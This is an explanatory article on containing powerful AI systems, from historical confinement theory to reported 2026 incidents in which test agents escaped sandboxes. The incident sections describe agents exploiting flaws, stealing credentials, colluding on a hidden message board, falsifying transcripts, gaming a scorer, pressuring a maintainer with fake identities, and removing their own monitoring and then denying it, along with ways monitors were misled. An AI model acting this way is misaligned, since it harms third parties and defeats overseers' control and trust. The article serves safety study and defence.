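# Containment versus escape prevention for powerful AI systems

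## What is the difference between preventing escape and containing an AI system?

Escape prevention and containment both aim to limit the harm that a powerful AI system could do if it does not behave as its makers intend. Escape prevention aims to stop the system from getting past a boundary, while containment aims to keep its effects on the world within limits whether or not it gets past. The two overlap a good deal, and many writers use the terms interchangeably, but they require different work. Preventing escape is mostly a job for security engineers. Containment needs them too, along with people who decide which networks and machines the system can access, who has to approve its actions, and who can switch it off.

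Both respond to the worry that researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classifies this as a hypothesized malfunction, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless gives separate headings to loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations.

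### What can cross a boundary

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training has set. The file does nothing by itself. Software has to load it onto processors, give it text or an image, and pass on its output. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can do this. An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a browser or a command line, that let it act over many steps without a human choosing each one. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the international report's concern that this autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

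Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, a software environment that restricts a program's access to the machine and network around it. For dangerous work they may add an air gap, which means the computer system has no network connection to the outside. Both are ways to enforce a boundary between what a system may reach or change and everything else, but the boundary need not coincide with a physical or software barrier. If an agent has permission to visit only one website, it crosses the boundary by visiting any other, even though it uses the same internet connection. A system can also cross a boundary while staying inside the laboratory, for example by editing the log of its own behaviour. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expect that an unsafe advanced system would try to falsify its own tests and tamper with the monitoring,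 which an air gap does nothing to prevent.

An escape happens when an AI system's weights, running processes or actions cross its operators' boundaries without authorisation. The remedy depends on which of these has crossed.

A copy of a model's weights may get out through exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a protected system. An outside thief or a dishonest employee can do this without the model initiating it. The original file stays where it was, so nothing appears to be missing, and switching off the original does not affect the copy.

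An AI agent may run commands on outside machines while its weights and its own computation stay on the developer's hardware. The developer can still shut the agent down, but doing so won't undo changes it has already made on other people's computers or stop programs it has left running there.

An AI system can also influence the outside world through its outputs or through people. A permitted output is anything the system is allowed to send out, such as an answer, code or a design. Readers act on answers, and programmers paste code into other systems. An output the operators authorised is not an escape, however bad the results, but talking a guard into opening the network is. The paper *Risks and mitigation strategies*, on AI systems that only answer questions, argues that such influence is a risk because a machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a human has time to work out the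 right reply in any conversation. James Babcock, in slides for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore treats a container as something that enforces a policy on who may look at which outputs. His strictest policy allows only a few multiple-choice questions, so that only a few bits of information ever come out.

### One agent under both strategies

Escape prevention lowers the chance that an AI system escapes, and it succeeds if nothing escapes. Containment uses physical, digital and institutional measures to limit the system's effects on the world, including the effects of its permitted outputs and its effects after an escape. It succeeds if those effects stay within the limit. Escape prevention is therefore one part of containment, and often a large part. Containment can fail without an escape, for example if a system that never leaves its sandbox supplies the design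 for a weapon. It can also succeed after escape prevention fails, for example if the system breaks out into an empty network and an operator cuts the power ten minutes later, before it has any effect beyond the limit.

These definitions are stipulations, and the one for containment is incomplete because it doesn't specify what "bounded" means. A crossing either happened or did not, even if nobody noticed, but whether damage is bounded depends on the bound chosen. An operator's claim of containment therefore means little unless the operator names a bound, such as that no damage spreads beyond a particular network or that any damage can be undone with a day's work.

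A company might, for example, use an agent to test its software for flaws before release. This is realistic, since AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that an agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. It is also hard to make safe, because a sandbox is itself software, and an agent that is good at finding flaws in software may well be good at finding them in sandboxes. The right-hand column of the table lists only what containment adds to escape prevention.

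| | Escape prevention | What containment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Before a breach | Run the agent in a sandbox with no route to the internet; give it a copy of the software and no real passwords; repair known flaws in the sandbox | Put the test machines on a network that holds nothing of value; settle who can order a shutdown, and rehearse it |
| During normal use | Block and record attempts to reach other machines; stop the run if one occurs | Have a person read each flaw report before it leaves the team; restrict who receives working attack code; check the agent's repairs before installing them |
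| After a breach | Find the hole and close it before the next run | Cut off the affected network; cancel passwords; search for copies; warn the owners of any machine the agent reached; restore clean backups |

The middle row makes the most difference to daily work. The agent's whole purpose is to send out descriptions of flaws. If a description reaches a criminal before the company has issued a repair, it does harm even though the agent has not escaped, and no measure in the left-hand column would catch it. The entry for escape prevention in the bottom row is short because once the agent is out, the strategy has failed at its own goal, and the only step left is to improve the barrier for next time.

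Both strategies rely on defence in depth, the use of several protective layers so that a single failure does not let the agent through. Escape prevention places these layers between the agent and the outside. Containment also places some around things the agent could damage, such as a customer database or payment system, and those layers keep working after the agent escapes.

### Lampson's leaky program

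The technical problem predates any AI system that would need confining. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service might do its job badly, which would leave wrong answers as evidence, or it might leak the data to its owner, which would generally leave no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem".

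He listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs that somebody is entitled to see, such as the bill, which the owner has to receive and in which the service can encode information. Covert channels are features of the machine that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a service can signal to any program that watches the computer's load by raising and lowering that load.

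Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system are calls, and some of them leak. He instead let a confined program call others that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system must then block every channel, and Lampson conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the customer determine what goes into them and the operating system enforce it, slowing the program down if necessary. Where enforcement is too burdensome, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may instead cap the amount of information a covert channel carries. This is close to containment, since it allows leakage but limits the amount.

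Lampson's confinement problem was narrower than the one AI developers face. He was concerned with data leaking out, and in each of his examples an accomplice outside is waiting to receive it. The textbook chapter *Confinement Problem* later widened "confinement" to mean preventing processes from taking any disallowed action, and it gives virtual machines and sandboxes as the methods for doing so.

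### Bostrom's methods of capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the program itself as the adversary. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how developers could control a machine far more intelligent than they are. He divided the answers into motivation selection, which shapes the machine's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. A summary of the chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes four methods of capability control: boxing, stunting, tripwires and incentives.

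Boxing restricts the machine's contact with the world. Developers can restrict it physically, by removing robotic arms and blocking radio signals, or they can limit the information that goes in and out, in the extreme case to "yes" and "no" over a teletype. Bostrom thinks perfect isolation is virtually impossible, because any contact with people compromises it and people can be manipulated. Stunting weakens the machine with slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Developers have to weaken it enough that it can't overcome the handicap, but not so much that it becomes dumb software. Tripwires shut the project down when a detector registers an attempt to break out, a test reveals a new ability, or monitors find a suspicious change in the machine's internal processing. Bostrom worries that developers will lose patience with tripwires that keep interrupting them.

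Incentive methods give an AI system reasons to cooperate. One version uses reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that the machine values above everything else and that its keepers will destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token delivers 99% of all the value the machine can ever obtain, the second delivers 99% of what is left, and so on. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries a risk below 1%, the machine cooperates, because all the later tokens together are worth only a hundredth of the remaining value, too little for a long-term plot to make up for the extra risk. Bostrom himself has doubts about this method, because the machine may come to distrust the people who hand out the tokens and take precautions against them, and those people may be unable to tell whether the machine's results are good for them.

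Boxing is the only one of these methods that is purely escape prevention, though a tripwire that detects a break-out also serves that purpose. Stunting and incentives, if they work at all, could in principle keep working after a system escapes, so they belong to containment in the wider sense. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay the problem, because a careless developer may build a machine without limits while a careful one holds another back. The guide also cites the economist Robin Hanson, whose proposal does not involve boxing. He thinks it matters less whether AI systems have the right values than whether they are subject to the institutions that keep the peace among people.

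### Containment in a fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines confinement and containment separately, which makes room for measures like Hanson's that the language of AI boxing did not clearly cover. Confinement covers restrictions that designers build into an AI system's hardware or software, such as a metal box that blocks radio emissions or software that lets the machine only answer questions. Containment is any measure that restricts the system's ability to affect the rest of the world. It includes confinement and measures outside the system, such as other AI systems that hold the dangerous one in check or steps that the rest of society takes.

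Both definitions require only that the restriction keep the machine from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority in technology and other respects to dominate the world completely. By that standard, an agent that broke into a dozen companies and went no further would still count as contained. It would have escaped in the sense defined earlier, however, and whether it had been contained would depend on the bound its operators had specified.

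Barrett and Baum place containment in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how an accident could come about. The accident stands at the top, in this case a global catastrophe that a superintelligent machine causes. Its possible causes branch out below, and logic gates join them: an AND gate needs every cause beneath it, an OR gate needs only one. At the top of their tree an AND gate joins two events. The machine gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. For the machine to gain the advantage, three conditions must hold:

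- self-improvement can in fact take an AI system to superintelligence;
- people build a "seed AI", a machine able to start that process;
- containment fails.

For its actions to be unsafe, three more must hold:

- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the machine does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

The catastrophe happens only if all six conditions hold, so containment can be worth having even for somebody who expects it to fail fairly often. If q is the chance that the other five conditions hold, and c is the chance that containment fails when they do, then the chance of catastrophe is q × c, and halving c halves it. Barrett and Baum put no numbers into the tree because they consider many of the values highly uncertain. The value of c would be especially hard to measure because it is the failure rate for a superintelligent machine with unsafe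 goals, and tests on weaker or better-behaved systems are likely to underestimate it.

Lower in the tree, "containment fails" divides into a failure of the limits on self-improvement and a failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. The paper joins these with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. It must mean "and", because a superintelligence that stays contained has by definition gained no decisive advantage. Containment of the superintelligence fails if the developers never set it up or if the machine escapes. Escape therefore appears two levels below "containment fails", as one way it can happen. The definition of containment also includes measures by the rest of society, but these are not among the interventions in the tree. Barrett and Baum state in a footnote that they do not model them.

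Most writers have not kept to this distinction. Babcock and colleagues use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably to mean a set of barriers. They set out requirements for a container in which to test advanced systems, and they agree that it is not a long-term solution. People who respond to computer break-ins use "containment" in nearly the opposite way, for what they do once an intruder is inside, such as cutting infected machines off the network. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has extended the word to cover society's control over a whole technology. To assess a claim that containment works, or that it is hopeless, a reader needs to know which meaning the writer intended. For example, a demonstration that every sandbox has flaws would be strong evidence against containment in Babcock's sense but would have little bearing on the incident responder's.

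### The reactor comparison

Nuclear engineers distinguish the two ideas more easily because each has its own hardware. Cooling systems and automatic shutdown are meant to prevent a meltdown, and the containment is for a meltdown that happens anyway. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the containment as a gas-tight shell or other enclosure that confines radioactive products an accident might otherwise release into the air.

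Prevention failed step by step at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor shut itself down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, while instruments indicated that it was closed. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, so they cut back the emergency water, and the core overheated. About half of the core melted, but the containment building stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material, according to an older NRC account. The roughly two million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem above background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Small amounts of gas did escape on the morning of the accident. Workers had to vent about 43,000 curies of krypton in July 1980, and they did not finish removing the fuel until 1990.

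In 1986 a power surge at Chernobyl led to explosions that lifted the 1,000-ton cover off the reactor, and a fire burned for ten days. According to *Chernobyl Accident and Its Consequences*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry group, the plant lacked the fortified containment structure common elsewhere, and radioactive material escaped into the environment. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, disputes this. It says that Chernobyl did have a containment building, which the accident overwhelmed, and it cites a 1990 study by the American regulator as finding that none of five American designs could stay intact in a severe accident. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, and they partly disagree about what counts as containment. Three Mile Island supports the conclusion that a separate last layer can hold after the earlier layers have failed, but it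 does not establish that the layer will hold in every accident. Regulators also have not settled whether every reactor needs one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* objects to a March 2026 permit for a reactor in Wyoming whose design lacks a containment structure.

The comparison with a nuclear reactor has a serious limit because a capable AI agent might search for weaknesses in its containment. Engineers can estimate the heat and pressure that a reactor building must bear, but an agent might try one weakness after another and learn from each attempt. A faulty instrument misled the operators at Three Mile Island by accident, whereas an AI system could produce misleading readings deliberately. Radioactive material that gets out also disperses and decays, while anyone who holds stolen model weights can keep copying them without loss. Finally,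 a power station can seal off its radioactive material and still deliver electricity, but an AI system's product is its output, which can itself carry some of the harm.

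## How have AI systems got out of their test environments?

The best-documented escapes of 2026 happened at AI developers and a government institute, mostly during tests of hacking skill. Before they release a model, developers run these tests to learn what harm people could do with it. In many of them, called "capture the flag", the tester hides a secret string (the flag) on another machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop released models from doing such work, because the filters would hide what the model can do. Only the sandbox and the network around it then contain an agent that has instructions to attack something.

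The agents got out in different ways. Some found software flaws that nobody had known about. Others used a connection that their operators wrongly believed was closed. At the British institute, the agents had internet access by design, and the problem was how they used it.

### An escape on request

The mildest case comes from tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced on April 7. A simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox and told it to break out and message the researcher in charge. The model could reach only a system that connected to a few approved services. It used what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit to get through that system to the wider internet. Futurism reported that the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email from the model.

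The model had permission to try to break out, so doing so was not an escape in the strict sense. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, the model then went beyond its instructions by posting details of the exploit on public websites, which did count as an escape. The test is good evidence that a 2026 model could defeat a real network restriction, but weak evidence about how often one would try unprompted. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic decided against a general release and offered the model only to approved partners who work on defensive security.

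### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment without being told to. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must write a working attack on a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters off, and an unreleased research model trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that stored software packages and could fetch more from outside. The service was a third-party product with several unreported flaws. All the agents shared it, so they could leave notes there for one another.

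The behaviour began two months earlier, in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the package service to get them. Four days later an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

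In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents kept going until the service collapsed under the load on July 4. Responders found the intrusion only after the collapse. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they had found, and let the hacking tests resume on July 7.

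About a day later an agent reached an outside website through another unknown flaw in the rebuilt service. Agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material relevant to their tasks. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. From July 11 to 13 agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the worker processes that serve its datasets and to download four private code repositories. They got from a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Along the way they used a stranger's account at another company for storage and broke into a customer's application running at a cloud provider.

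Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking its internal infrastructure. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents had got back onto the internet, and a week since the attack had ended. OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on July 21.

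The company stopped ExploitGym, removed the package service from the research environment, shut down the research model and locked its weights away. It has since started to rebuild the environment on the assumption that any one part may fail.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at the company and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a shared message board in the package service and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

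Fortune reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, and OpenAI still describes the behaviour as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked more than to find the answers.

The investigators' explanation starts from the fact that many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's developers put the share at around 30 to 40%, and in OpenAI's tests no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they inferred from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way, so they went into Hugging Face to look for clues about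 how to fool this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the flags would have passed.

The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

These findings need some caution. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, and the investigation's scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read much of them, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

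The agents had also tampered with the evidence. Babcock and colleagues predicted in 2017 that an unsafe system would do this. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions an agent had falsified, though the investigators found only small and obvious trials. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless OpenAI and the investigators are describing different logs.

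### A boundary that was open all along

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In September it added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

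All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The prompts told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models did not have to bypass any barriers to get out, and they broke into their victims' systems mostly by basic means such as guessing weak passwords.

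| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target; took credentials and user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
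| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica, later concluded that it was real, and stopped |

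Anthropic took far longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light in August. The earliest of the other three happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The two victims that the company initially reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing, and found no other case as serious.

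It had stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day the review began. Since then it has installed monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set security requirements for partners who test its models without filters.

### Access that the testers had granted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes gives its agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what a model can do. Its *Incident Report* describes these as "deliberately permissive conditions". From July 25 to 28, AISI ran two hacking challenges 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without AISI's approval.

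AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. AISI wrote in its technical paper that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

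AISI noticed on July 28, when unusual amounts of data left its systems. Cyber Daily reports that AISI opened an investigation within an hour. It then ended the tests and quarantined the environments. The agent had been working on a stranger's software project for three days, which is a long time but much shorter than in the other cases. AISI had the advantage of monitoring a connection it knew was open.

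A better firewall would not have helped, because the agents were using access they were supposed to have. The boundary concerned their conduct, and AISI had not told them explicitly what they must not do on the internet. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the institute lists this omission among the possible causes. Still, the agents should not have needed a written rule against pressuring a volunteer with invented people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI on "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and notes that they were more severe than the institute had anticipated.

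AISI's rate of one run in twelve is far higher than the rate from Anthropic's first count, about one in 23,500, partly because the two measure different things. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, by agents that all had an open internet connection, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across runs in which internet access was only possible. AISI's figure better indicates what happens once an agent without filters is online, though it comes from two challenges and mostly from one model.

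A low rate is less reassuring when a developer runs many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for one evaluation, and at that scale an event with odds of one in 23,500 should happen about once.

### Were these only operator errors?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had been misinformed about where they were and did what the exercise asked. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and treats the episode as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. It cites the publication's summer reporting of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor".

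There is good evidence for this view. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been offline as intended. OpenAI's agents did find new flaws, but staff had several chances to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report as an account of signals that the company missed or failed to act on. One of the flaws that agents used to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19 was already public.

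Yet the same error produced different results with different models. Anthropic showed this with resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model partway through a recorded run, change the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. Extra signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model's decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, but the model carried on in most of the reruns.

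Anthropic has therefore withdrawn its July verdict. It admits that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, which favours whatever reading of the evidence lets the task continue. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own case, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

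Someone who blames operator error could answer that developers also made the models. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. It released a version trained without those tasks, partly because its employees found that version more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. But if "operator error" includes such choices, it includes nearly everything a developer does, and the term is no longer useful for identifying what to fix.

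More importantly, operators will always make errors, so any strategy for holding a dangerous system has to survive them. The 2026 record strongly supports this. Two companies with security expertise left the same kind of connection open from January to July without noticing. When one of them looked for the consequences, its first search missed a case. OpenAI's responders saw an alert and made a judgment that probably seemed reasonable at the time. None of this required unusual carelessness. The operators at Three Mile Island also misread their situation, and such errors are a reason to build reactors with containment buildings.

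Escape prevention can be improved. The most common failure of the year was also the easiest to prevent, since a tester can check before a run whether the machines can reach the internet. Better alarms should also help, although the evidence on them is mixed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor also treated it as one. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

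Much of what limited the damage was outside the developers' control. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, but many of their runs had already ended by then, for reasons the investigators could not establish. PyPI's automatic security systems took down the malicious package in less than an hour. These measures worked as containment, but neither developer had arranged them, and a victim with weaker defences would not have had them.

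### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

AISI's figure of one run in twelve is not a rate for everyday work with a released model, such as tidying a spreadsheet. The agents in these tests were instructed to attack something, ran for many hours, and often faced tasks with no legitimate solution, all without the usual filters. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production software and instructions can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic reports that its filters against hacking would have blocked its three main incidents. A second safeguard, which reviews an agent's actions one by one, would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 case and 55% in the Opus 4.7 case, but only 7% in the case of the internal research model. Each company tested its own safeguards after the incidents, so these figures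 probably overstate how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic also says this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own results make that hard to accept in full. The company built simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that a model could finish only by going outside its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models do better, but the older ones tried to get out even though the tasks were not hacking exercises. OpenAI's agents also tried to get past their restrictions outside a hacking exercise in May, when all they lacked was a spreadsheet source and a protein file.

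A model's behavior seems to depend less on the subject of the task than on whether it can finish the task honestly and what training has taught it to do when it can't. Anthropic rebuilt the Hugging Face attack as a simplified simulation with an impossible task and a message board full of hints. None of its production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward attacked in 38% of runs. OpenAI found that its research model probed off-limits infrastructure more often during one of its training runs because it sometimes earned a reward for doing so.

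Developers ordinarily work with new models under test conditions. They train and evaluate a model before adding the safeguards of a finished product, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

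## What would it take to keep a system behind a digital boundary?

Ten years before the incidents of 2026, researchers had worked out what a safe test environment needs. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. Developers learn what such a system is like mainly by testing it, but testing a dangerous system may itself be dangerous. The paper therefore proposed a "container", a set of changes to the software around and beneath an AI system that maintains certain guarantees whatever the system does. The container has to work even if the system turns out to be far more intelligent than its developers expected.

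The paper's example is a system that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A capable system might use such bugs to set its score to the largest number the game can store, then look for a way into the host computer, which might allow a larger number. It could do all this without having escape as a goal. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they got into Hugging Face while trying to satisfy an automatic scorer.

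### Six requirements for a container

A container must block every input and output channel that its developers did not intend. Internet access is the most obvious, but others include radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that remain on a disk, and anything a system can store during one test and read during the next. Developers should be able to name everything the system interacts with. OpenAI could not have done this while its package service also served as a message board.

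The system must also have no direct control over its log files or over what programmers see when they pause and inspect it. Otherwise, it may show them something other than the computation it performed.

A container needs reliable checks that run alongside the system and shut it down if it misbehaves or explores parts of the computer it was not designed to use. The system should be unable to remove these checks or examine them in detail. *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes two cases at OpenAI in early October 2026 in which agents weakened safeguards during internal programming work. One agent turned off alerts to the security team. Another removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and had then taken ordinary programming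 instructions as permission to weaken them.

Tests should be reproducible, so that researchers can add measuring tools, rerun the system on the same inputs and get the same behaviour. Any randomness should come from a recorded starting number, called a seed. Without reruns, a single result can mislead researchers, as Anthropic learned when the research model that had stopped its own attack carried on in most of the reruns.

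After each test, the container must restore the hardware to a clean state. The system must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into a device, because those changes can survive a wipe of everything else. A reset removes what a system left behind but does not repair the weaknesses it used. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, and an agent got out through another flaw about a day later.

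Finally, experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware must not be able to communicate with each other. The 1,200 agents that found one another in July show how important this is.

No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build a container mostly from existing tools.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

The 2016 paper grades containment measures by how much they burden the developer. A light measure, such as an off-switch within easy reach, is about as burdensome as adopting a software library. A medium one noticeably reduces the system's performance or makes it harder to develop. A heavy one, such as restricting the system to a few multiple-choice answers, severely limits its performance, development or usefulness.

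These grades reflect how burdensome a measure is, and a light one can still be effective. Checking that the test machines are really offline is a light measure, and it would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. The paper argued that earlier proposals were so burdensome that no competitive project would adopt them. It described light measures as sufficient for the research of 2016, but probably not for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

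By this scale, OpenAI's 2026 safeguards are at least medium. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and acknowledges "great cost and delays" from the new security work as a whole.

How much a container hinders researchers' work also affects whether it stays closed. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues warned that researchers may tolerate a container's limits up to a point, then break something essential to get around one. OpenAI's staff didn't have to break anything in July because the company had already built in an exception, the package service. A developer who removes such a service has to provide what it supplied another way, or staff will be tempted to put it back.

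### The layers from the inside out

Babcock and colleagues wanted overlapping layers of containment, so that a system could attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. They would put the alarms in the outer layers, where the system could less easily detect or disable them. A developer in 2026 has roughly six such layers available, and each misses a different kind of failure that the others are meant to catch.

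The innermost layer is the operating-system sandbox. An operating system's core, the kernel, controls every program's access to files, memory and devices. A sandbox makes the kernel block any action that is not on a short list of permitted ones. This stops an agent from simply opening a network connection or reading another user's files. The remaining weakness is the kernel itself, because all the sandboxes on a machine depend on it and one flaw may open them all.

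Such flaws are plentiful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports on an automated search that OpenAI ran in mid-October on the kernel of Linux, the operating system behind most cloud computing. AI agents listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours and eventually turned 948 distinct flaws into working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $1,280 each. The target was a standard desktop system. Many of the attacks might not work from inside a strict sandbox, which exposes less of the kernel than an ordinary user can reach, but an agent needs only one that does. By the end of the ten-day project, the main version of Linux had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws.

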